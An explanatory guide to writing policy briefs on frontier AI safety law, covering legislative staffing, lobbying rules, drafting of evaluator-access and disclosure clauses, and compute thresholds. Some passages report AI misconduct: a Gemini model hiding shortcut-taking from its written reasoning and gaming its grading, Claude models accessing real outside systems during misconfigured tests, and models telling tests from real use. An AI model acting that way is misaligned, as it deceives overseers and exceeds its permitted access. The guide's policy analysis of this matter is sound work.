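# Writing policy briefs for legislatures and regulators on frontier AI safety requirements

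## What is a policy brief on frontier AI, and who writes and reads it?

A policy brief is a short document that sets out a problem and asks a named institution to take a stated action. Briefs on frontier AI usually ask a legislature or regulator to impose a safety requirement, which is a binding duty on the companies that train the most capable AI models, intended to prevent or limit severe harm. Campaign groups, research institutes, AI companies and trade associations all write these briefs. Aides and officials read them first and are often the only readers.

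A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions in biology and draft a letter. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. The harms that briefs discuss most include AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Because the frontier keeps advancing, each law has its own definition of the models it covers, often based on the amount of computation used to train them.

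### The brief and its relatives

Unlike a research report, a policy brief makes an ask, which is a request that its reader take a specific action, such as sponsoring an amendment or changing a clause. Some asks commit the reader to very little. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide*, written for volunteers in its campaign to halt frontier development, advises those with no bill to support to make a request anyway, such as asking the member to prioritize AI safety and talk to colleagues. An office can agree to that and do nothing, whereas a request to replace one definition in a named bill gets a yes, a no or a counter-offer.

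Several other kinds of document serve similar purposes. A one-page handout, left behind after a meeting, is short enough for an aide to take in at a glance. Longer reference sheets are used in the same way. Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), for example, lists the leaders, jurisdiction and recent AI work of each relevant committee. A memo goes to one reader, often in confidence, and usually comes from inside the office. A coalition letter puts many signatures under one request, and much of its influence comes from who signed it. Written evidence responds to a parliamentary committee's call for submissions, the usual route at Westminster. Testimony is a witness's statement to a hearing, spoken or filed on paper. In *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026), the founder of a congressional staffing-data platform opens by asking a House subcommittee for better use of money that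 Congress has already appropriated, not for a new programme. A model bill is finished statutory text that a legislator can introduce. A public comment responds to an agency's published proposal, which in the United States happens under the notice-and-comment procedure.

### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature makes and amends statutes, and a regulator fills in the details they leave open and enforces the resulting rules. In the United States, only Congress can pass binding national laws, as 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* explains, and agencies work within the powers Congress gives them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, decides which advanced chips companies may export and to whom. State legislatures also make law, and those of California and New York have enacted transparency rules for frontier developers. In the European Union, the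 Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt legislation, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises how providers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act.

The division between legislatures and regulators determines what a brief can usefully request. A regulator cannot grant itself a power that its statute does not give it, however good the argument. A legislature can create the power, but it is badly placed to keep a testing protocol up to date.

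### What the reader has to work with

Each member of the US House of Representatives may employ eighteen permanent staff and four more in categories such as interns and part-timers, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023, last updated June 2026). Most of them do work other than legislation, such as answering the phones, running the district office, dealing with the press and helping constituents who have problems with a federal agency. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* puts legislative staff at about 21% of the workforce in House offices, and interns and other temporary staff at 19%. In an office of 22, that would leave four or five people to cover everything on which Congress votes. Offices have little money to hire more. The average House office allowance is $1.93 million and has not changed since 2023, and offices spent about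 71% of it on staff in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Members' Representational Allowance* (2026).

Senators have larger staffs. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, counted 4,162 people in senators' offices in 2022, or about 42 per senator, 25 of them in Washington. The counts are approximate because they come from telephone directories.

Nobody seems to keep a good count of how many subjects each aide covers. The University of Virginia's *Description of the Field*, a careers page, says five or six in some offices, and 80,000 Hours describes portfolios as "mile-wide". Committee aides specialise more, and their committees decide which bills advance, but there are few of these aides. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose remit also covers science and transport, listed 71 staff in 2022.

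For these aides, AI is one more subject to cover. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him with the same problem: "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, a trainer who teaches congressional offices to use the technology reported that many staffers had never logged on to ChatGPT.

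A British MP has less support still. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices, allows each MP £276,540 for staff in 2026–27, or £296,080 in the London area (*Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets*, IPSA, 2026). That budget fits a notional office of five full-time staff, though many MPs employ more, according to a parliamentary answer (*Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, Nichols, 2026). IPSA told the UK Parliament that some offices have ten or more people, though part-time contracts raise that number. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), an account by an adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, puts the usual team at three to five people, many of them busy with constituency work, and reports that some members of the House of Lords had no dedicated staff.

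Legislatures have their own researchers. The Congressional Research Service supplies all of Congress with reports, confidential memoranda and briefings. It employs about 600 people, more than 400 of them analysts, lawyers and other researchers, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service*. Citizen Portal's automated summary of a June 2026 hearing recorded about 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices a year, and roughly twelve analysts to summarise the 17,000 or so bills in a typical cycle. The service summarises about 97% of the bills that reach the floor, typically a day beforehand. Thousands of others get a late summary or none, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*. An aide who wants to understand a bill while its text can still change may therefore have to look elsewhere.

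Congress created a specialist body for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. It produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Newt Gingrich's Republican majority abolished it and, in the same drive, cut staff at the Congressional Research Service by more than 20%, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. A technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019 and does part of the assessment office's former work. Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI for parliament six months after ChatGPT's launch, Transformer reported.

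At Westminster, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, reviewed briefings called POSTnotes for both Houses, and the House of Commons Library answers individual MPs' questions. The European Parliamentary Research Service writes briefings on proposed EU laws and supports the Parliament's own technology-assessment panel. These services owe their position to neutrality, so they can lay out the options on incident reporting but leave it to outside authors to press a member to choose one and propose an amendment.

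### Who writes briefs, and who pays

| Type of author | Examples | What they usually want | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigns | ControlAI, PauseAI, Future of Life Institute | Binding limits on the most capable models, in some cases a halt | Individual donors, a few of them very large |
| Research institutes | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Centre for the Governance of AI, Ada Lovelace Institute | Rules that fit the evidence; their positions vary | Foundations, some government grants |
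| Civil-liberties and consumer groups | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Public Citizen, the European consumer body BEUC | Protection from surveillance, discrimination and unsafe products | Foundations, members; EU grants for BEUC |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Rules they can meet at tolerable cost | Revenue and investors |
| Trade associations | TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association, techUK | Uniform and light duties across their membership | Company subscriptions |
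| Opponents of regulation | Abundance Institute, R Street Institute, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Few new duties, and federal law in place of state laws | Donors; for the firm, its own funds |

Organizations in the same category can take different positions. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill in 2025, while trade associations for the wider technology industry opposed it. Civil-liberties groups want regulation as much as safety campaigns do, but some regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that people already suffer.

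Company spending is the easiest to see. According to Transformer's reading of the disclosures, Meta spent $26 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, so the share spent on AI is unknown.

Philanthropic funding has drawn sharper criticism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supplied the founding grant for CSET and has funded many groups that work on catastrophic risk from AI. It also backs the Horizon Fellowship, which places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that these fellows were working on AI in influential offices. Critics objected that one donor network, with ties to leading AI companies, was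 in effect paying for part of the legislature's staff and steering it towards speculative dangers. Two months later Politico described a separate group of Senate AI fellows funded partly by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies. Critics have continued to complain that fellowships are too close to the industry.

Horizon answered that its programme did not exist to pursue particular policy goals. TechCongress (2026), which runs a similar fellowship, sends equal numbers of fellows to Democratic and Republican offices. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially when skilled people then stay in government. He objects that Congress does not hire the expertise itself, although it could.

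Kosar's point is the strongest on either side, because an office that loses its fellow goes back to relying on company briefings rather than becoming independent. But placing fellows equally with both parties answers only the charge of party bias. Opinion on AI risk doesn't follow party lines, so a programme could balance the parties and still recruit from one school of thought. The easiest remedy is disclosure, because an aide who knows who paid for a brief, or for the colleague who recommended it, can find the opposing one.

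### Where informing ends and lobbying begins

US tax law has the most precise test of whether a brief is lobbying. A 501(c)(3) charity, which can receive tax-deductible donations, lobbies a legislature directly when it gives a legislator or an aide its view on specific legislation. A brief that explains how evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities is education, but it normally becomes lobbying if it adds "please support section 4 of this bill". Specific legislation can include a proposal that no legislator has introduced yet, so many briefs count as lobbying.

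Two exceptions to the lobbying rules are useful to charities. The first covers a published analysis that reaches a conclusion about a bill, provided that it sets out the facts fully and fairly, circulates beyond one side of the debate and does not directly urge readers to act. The second covers technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, though the same text can be lobbying if the charity sends it unasked.

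Charities may lobby within limits. Those that choose the spending test can spend 20% of their first $500,000 of annual expenditure on lobbying and a falling share after that, up to a lobbying limit of $1 million a year. A sister organisation with 501(c)(4) status can lobby without such a cap, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Comments to an agency on a proposed regulation do not count as lobbying under the tax rules.

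A separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, governs disclosure by both companies and non-profits. An organisation must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. The Act covers contacts with senior executive officials as well as with Congress. It exempts testimony to committees and comments filed on the public record.

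British rules are looser on disclosure. The statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. A company's own staff can brief ministers without registering, and nobody has to register just to brief a backbench MP. A charity may campaign for a change in the law if that serves its charitable purposes, but it may not support a party or exist solely for political purposes.

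The EU Transparency Register has the broadest scope. It covers activities that aim to influence EU policy or legislation, including position papers and draft amendments, whoever produces them. Registration is required to meet commissioners or speak at the Parliament's public hearings, and registrants must disclose their finances and the files they follow. A research institute that would describe its paper as educational in Washington may have to register in Brussels before presenting it there. Replies to an EU institution's direct request for facts or expertise are exempt.

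## How does a technical finding become a legal requirement?

A technical finding does not include a proposed legal requirement. An aide who reads that outside experts doubt a company's monitoring may start to worry, but still has nothing to put in a bill. Turning the finding into a clause takes six steps, and the brief's writer has to complete all of them because few offices employ anyone who could supply a missing one.

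1. Establish what the finding is and how strong it is. A conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is poor, and briefs often confuse the two. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them, dealt with such a case in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's survey of how people used the model told METR little, partly because the sample was small, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

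2. Name the risk on which the finding bears. Authors tend to reach for the gravest harm in sight. A model that cheats on coding tests has shown only that it cheats on coding tests. To get from there to loss of control, a brief must supply the links, for instance that developers will let the same model write the software that monitors its successors, and must admit which links nobody has tested.

3. Find what current law leaves uncovered. Some briefs overlook a general statute, on computer crime or product liability, that already reaches the conduct. Others treat a company's promise as though it were law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility, as Mowshowitz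 (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports. Whichever of them is right, the company could make the change alone.

4. Write the duty that would close the gap. "Developers shall ensure that their models are safe" is too vague for anyone to obey or enforce. A duty to use one named training method has the opposite fault, and may be obsolete before it takes effect.

5. Say how an outsider could check compliance. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks that most of what companies now say about loss of control would fail here. Their claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, argues Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A law that required more such claims would give an inspector nothing to inspect.

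6. Decide what follows from a breach. A duty without a penalty is a request. But a law that punishes an accident more heavily than the failure to report it gives a company a reason not to look for accidents.

### From METR's review to an access clause

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic reasoned that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser misalignment.

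Three METR researchers assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training against misalignment. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

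METR's finding is the judgment of three specialists who read one internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the text but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed it. A brief can therefore state that qualified reviewers who saw non-public material found the case for low risk incomplete, but not that METR found the models dangerous. An author who wants a halt to training will need other grounds for it.

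The finding bears on the risk that danger will rise without anyone outside the company noticing. If the risk is considered low mainly because current models have limited capabilities, that judgment holds only until a more capable model arrives. Safety would then depend more on safeguards, and METR had just lowered its assessment of one of the most important ones. This conclusion is a short inference from the review.

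METR saw the internal report because Anthropic chose to show it. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). To identify the gap in the law, a brief would have to check whether each audit duty already in force lets the auditor see what the company left out of its public documents and publish without the company's consent.

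Anthropic has since offered outsiders more access. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Evidently, an evaluator with very good access can still be unable to show the public why it reached its view, so a clause on evaluator access has to cover publication as well.

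Who the evaluator is also matters. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. A statute can remove the developer's power to revoke that authority or choose the evaluator, but it cannot produce trained evaluators, and a duty on every frontier developer would need many more of them than one non-profit can supply.

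A clause that takes account of all this might read:

> A frontier developer shall give an independent evaluator chosen by the Agency access to the models, records and staff that the evaluator reasonably needs to check the developer's risk report, including anything the developer left out of the public version. The evaluator may publish its findings, but shall remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public security, and shall state which conclusions depend on what it removed. A developer that refuses or obstructs access shall pay a civil penalty of up to [amount] for each day of the breach.

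The evaluator keeps a list of what it requested and what it received, and an Agency official with no technical training could check compliance by comparing the two. METR's November assessment contains a similar record, a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. An evaluator can also check redactions. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) read the redacted passages and judged against four criteria whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them.

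The penalty applies only to obstruction, so a developer whose evaluator writes a harsh review has broken no law. This fits the finding, since METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but still agreed with its conclusion.

Developers will object most to the second sentence of the clause. They would say that "trade secrets" is too narrow, because a training method can speed up a rival without meeting the legal definition. The objection has some merit even on safety grounds, since safety advocates also fear faster rivals. A drafter could address it by letting the developer ask the Agency for a wider redaction and requiring the Agency to decide within a fixed time. That would slow the process somewhat, but the company would no longer decide what the public may learn about it.

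### Why the law should not fix a training technique

The access clause leaves developers free to train their models as they like. A result from Google is the best recent argument for giving them that freedom.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of misconduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

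Suppose that a year earlier, a legislator had read some alarming transcripts and secured a sensible-sounding clause stating that "a developer shall train its models to eliminate plans to cheat from their written reasoning". Developers would have deliberately introduced the penalty that Google introduced by mistake. An inspector counting open mentions of shortcuts would have recorded a 61% drop and passed the model. But the people monitoring the model would have lost much of the text they relied on, and the developer could not have legally restored it.

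Banning any penalty on written reasoning would also be a mistake, for now, because the figures come from one accident at one company and a later training method may avoid the problem. A ban would also make every such accident an offence, so a company that discovered one would have to incriminate itself to warn the others. The issue extends beyond Google. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* has a heading about Anthropic exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

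A duty to disclose would apply the finding without writing a particular technique into law. The developer would have to report whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the model's written reasoning, and how it tested for misconduct that the reasoning did not mention. The second requirement matters more, because a developer that looks only at the reasoning will see the 61% and miss the rest. Lawmakers who want particular methods recommended can leave that to a regulator's guidance.

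### How to state uncertainty for a lay reader

Most aides cannot judge a technical study themselves, and experiments suggest that policymakers give little weight to study quality anyway, so the brief's author has to rate the strength of the evidence. The most useful habit is to separate observations, inferences and forecasts.

Anthropic's trouble with its own cybersecurity tests shows why a brief should separate observations, inferences and forecasts. In four tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Those are observations. Anthropic's account of why the models behaved this way was an inference. It told Congress in a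 letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list of complaints in Mowshowitz, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Whether a future model would do the same in ordinary use is a forecast, and four faulty tests cannot settle it. A brief can cover the observations, the inference and the forecast in one sentence each, provided that it does not present the inference as a fact.

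The *International AI Safety Report* is a good model of graded claims. More than 100 experts guided the work, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations, which left little reason to overstate the evidence. Its wording matches the kind of support each claim has, and it usually states what remains unknown.

| Kind of claim | Example from Bengio and colleagues | What they leave open |
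|---|---|---|
| Observed | People use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail | How common this is and how much harm it does |
| Not ruled out | New models released in 2025 might meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons | Whether they would do so in practice |
| Inferred | Models increasingly tell tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities | How often testers have missed them |
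| Forecast | Progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically | Which of these will happen |

Briefs distort the second row most often. Companies added safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" serious help to novices. Advocates leave out the uncertainty and say that the models can help to build weapons, while sceptics say that nobody has shown they can and leave out that the tests did not rule this out.

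Figures also need dates. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Leading models had moved well beyond that by the end of the year, so a brief that repeated the figure without its date would mislead readers about what AI agents can do.

Expert disagreement is easier for legislators to use when a brief names who disagrees. "Experts are divided" gives an aide no way to find out who is on which side or why. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A legislator can act on that, because the dispute is about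 a specific threshold and both organisations can be called as witnesses.

Verbal ratings also leave out information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low" in August, from "very low" in its previous report. Most people would take "low risk" to mean that they can stop worrying, and would miss the more important fact that the rating had gone up. A brief that quotes a rating should give the previous one and say who assigned it.

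The words "safe" and "aligned" cause trouble in this field because they sound like test results and seldom are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company runs fixed sets of test questions, monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains the limits of each method. An author who wants to write that a model is aligned should instead name the test and the result. This takes more words and is less reassuring, but it gives a sceptical reader something specific to question. For example, Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

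### Is the evidence too thin to legislate?

Opponents can use a candid brief to argue that perhaps legislators should wait, since the best reviewers can offer only a best guess and a sensible-looking rule about training would have backfired. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

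The case for waiting is compatible with believing the risks are real. Cotra, who takes loss of control very seriously, calls the science of it nascent. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether the models have merely been trained to do well on them. If researchers cannot agree on how to measure the risk, a statute that sets a limit on it is premature. A bad standard also does harm, because companies spend their safety budgets on meeting it and voters assume that somebody has dealt with the problem.

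This seems right as an argument against writing technical standards into law today, but it has much less force against duties to disclose, which produce the evidence that the objectors say is missing. Cotra herself concludes that the field needs far more concrete evidence before it can set standards, and that companies and outside investigators should publish as much of it as they can. She argues that competitors can seldom share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn from each other mostly through what they publish. She adds that scientists outside the companies, who gain less from moving fast, cannot contribute to standards without the facts, and that nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one if both publish only a verdict.

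The cybersecurity incidents show how preparing records for an outsider can lead a company to evidence about its own models that it had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If METR had been entitled only to the material Anthropic had already relied on, the missed set would have remained unexamined, which is why the clause above refers to what the evaluator reasonably needs.

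Anthropic was sharing those transcripts voluntarily, however, and an opponent of legislation could fairly ask what a legal duty would add. A duty would cover developers that volunteer nothing, and it would still apply if a company came to regret its openness. But it might also make candid companies more guarded. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing a good deal more in its August report than it had to, and a company's lawyers may come to treat a legal minimum as the most it should say. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

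Safety campaigners, by contrast, complain that disclosure takes time. Cotra herself doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI may speed up AI research. A legislature that spends two years collecting reports could find that they describe models nobody uses any more. A bill can address this by requiring access and disclosure now and naming the finding that would trigger a stronger duty, such as an independent evaluator's conclusion that a developer can no longer rely on its models' limited capabilities to keep the risk low. Both sides would then have to say what would change their minds before the results came in.

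## Which models and developers should a requirement cover?

A clause that begins "a frontier developer shall" has no effect until the bill defines a frontier developer. Drafters usually have to agree on this definition first, because it determines what every later duty will cost, who will pay and which companies will lobby against the bill.

Much of the bargaining is therefore about scope. Amendments in 2025 narrowed California's frontier bill, SB 53, to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, after negotiations with lawmakers, an amendment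 to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. For the developers that carry the most duties, the amendment replaced a test based on computation with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international rules and found that they largely agree on duties but diverge on scope. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

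### How to count training computation

Most frontier laws start with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one simple sum, such as multiplying two numbers. The standard estimate for a training run is:

> computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵. This is above the European Union's threshold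 of 10²⁵ and below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

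An estimate can easily go wrong for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. An author who put the larger number into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model exceeded the European threshold.

The computing used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts tasks, and the developer trains it to repeat what worked. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard most of them. Suppose the invented model had stopped at 15 trillion tokens, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the American threshold. Generating 10 trillion tokens of attempts would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and take it over the threshold, even before counting the computing used to train on them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and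 the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, both count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) together with the original run. Computing "for" reinforcement learning presumably includes the discarded attempts, but a company close to the threshold has a motive to interpret the wording as excluding them.

The wording causes more trouble for companies that adapt somebody else's model. Read literally, the Illinois definition counts the original training run toward the new developer's total computation. A ten-person firm that downloads a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and does a small amount of fine-tuning might then count as having trained a frontier model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuned models, according to a bill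 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. A brief on an American bill could recommend adding a similar threshold for modified models. The sponsor would give up little, and small firms would have one less real worry.

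### Revenue and spending

A developer's revenue is easier to verify than its computation because companies already keep audited accounts. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A revenue test misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was reportedly worth $32 billion. An earlier 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set a $50 million revenue minimum for all frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has no revenue minimum for its basic duties. Its two upper tiers add a test of spending on AI development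 over the previous three years.

The bill closes only part of the loophole that the post treats as fixed. To enter the "large" tier, a developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For the "very large" tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that spent $10 billion and earned nothing would stay in the basic tier and would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit. A one-line amendment could remove the revenue condition from the "large" tier. Sponsors may resist because they have promoted the bill as narrow. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's announcement of the bill (2026), Representative Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators needless red tape. That argument supports the spending test, but it doesn't justify exempting a company that spends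 billions.

Some bills use the cost of the training run itself. New York's original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Another Illinois General Assembly bill required a model to meet only one of two similar tests. This difference matters more each year as computation gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs under $70 million, and a law that requires both tests no longer covers the model.

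### Capability, users and designation

Measured capability is the criterion most closely tied to the harms legislators fear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommends choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule, so a law against AI-assisted cyberattacks might cover models that do well on hacking tests. But a developer has those results only after training, too late to trigger a duty to secure the training run. There is also no agreement on which tests to trust, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A capability trigger also gives companies a reason not to test thoroughly.

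The number of users is a sensible measure when the worry is that much of the economy will depend on one model. The EU AI Act lists 10,000 registered business users in the Union as one sign of high impact. The measure is of little use for addressing the risk of loss of control, which could happen before a model has any customers. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run often don't know how many people use it.

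An authority can also designate models individually. Under the EU Act, the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after weighing criteria such as its size, training data, test results and reach. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. In the United States, a federal executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Designation prevents developers from avoiding the rules by staying just below a published threshold, but it leaves them unable to tell in advance whether the rules will apply. An official could also spare a favoured company or target a disfavoured one, so a brief that recommends designation should also recommend published reasons and a right of appeal.

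### Internal use before release

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a law that applies only from release leaves their most capable systems uncovered for a time. The American state laws partly avoid this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company becomes a frontier developer in California once it has "trained or initiated the training of" a qualifying model. Illinois uses nearly the same words.

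Each duty can still have its own trigger. In Illinois, a developer must provide a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. But the developer's safety framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An author who wants to cover internal models therefore has to check the trigger for every duty, as well as the definition at the front of the bill.

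### The scope clauses compared

| Law or bill | Line for the model | Line for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, presumed to pose "systemic risk"; the Commission can designate others | None | Duties on model providers since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million annual revenue for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | As in California | In force from January 2027 |
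| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | As in California | Signed July 2026; safety frameworks due from January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, set by decree, with further criteria | None for the model safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending; higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | As introduced in the House, July 2026 |
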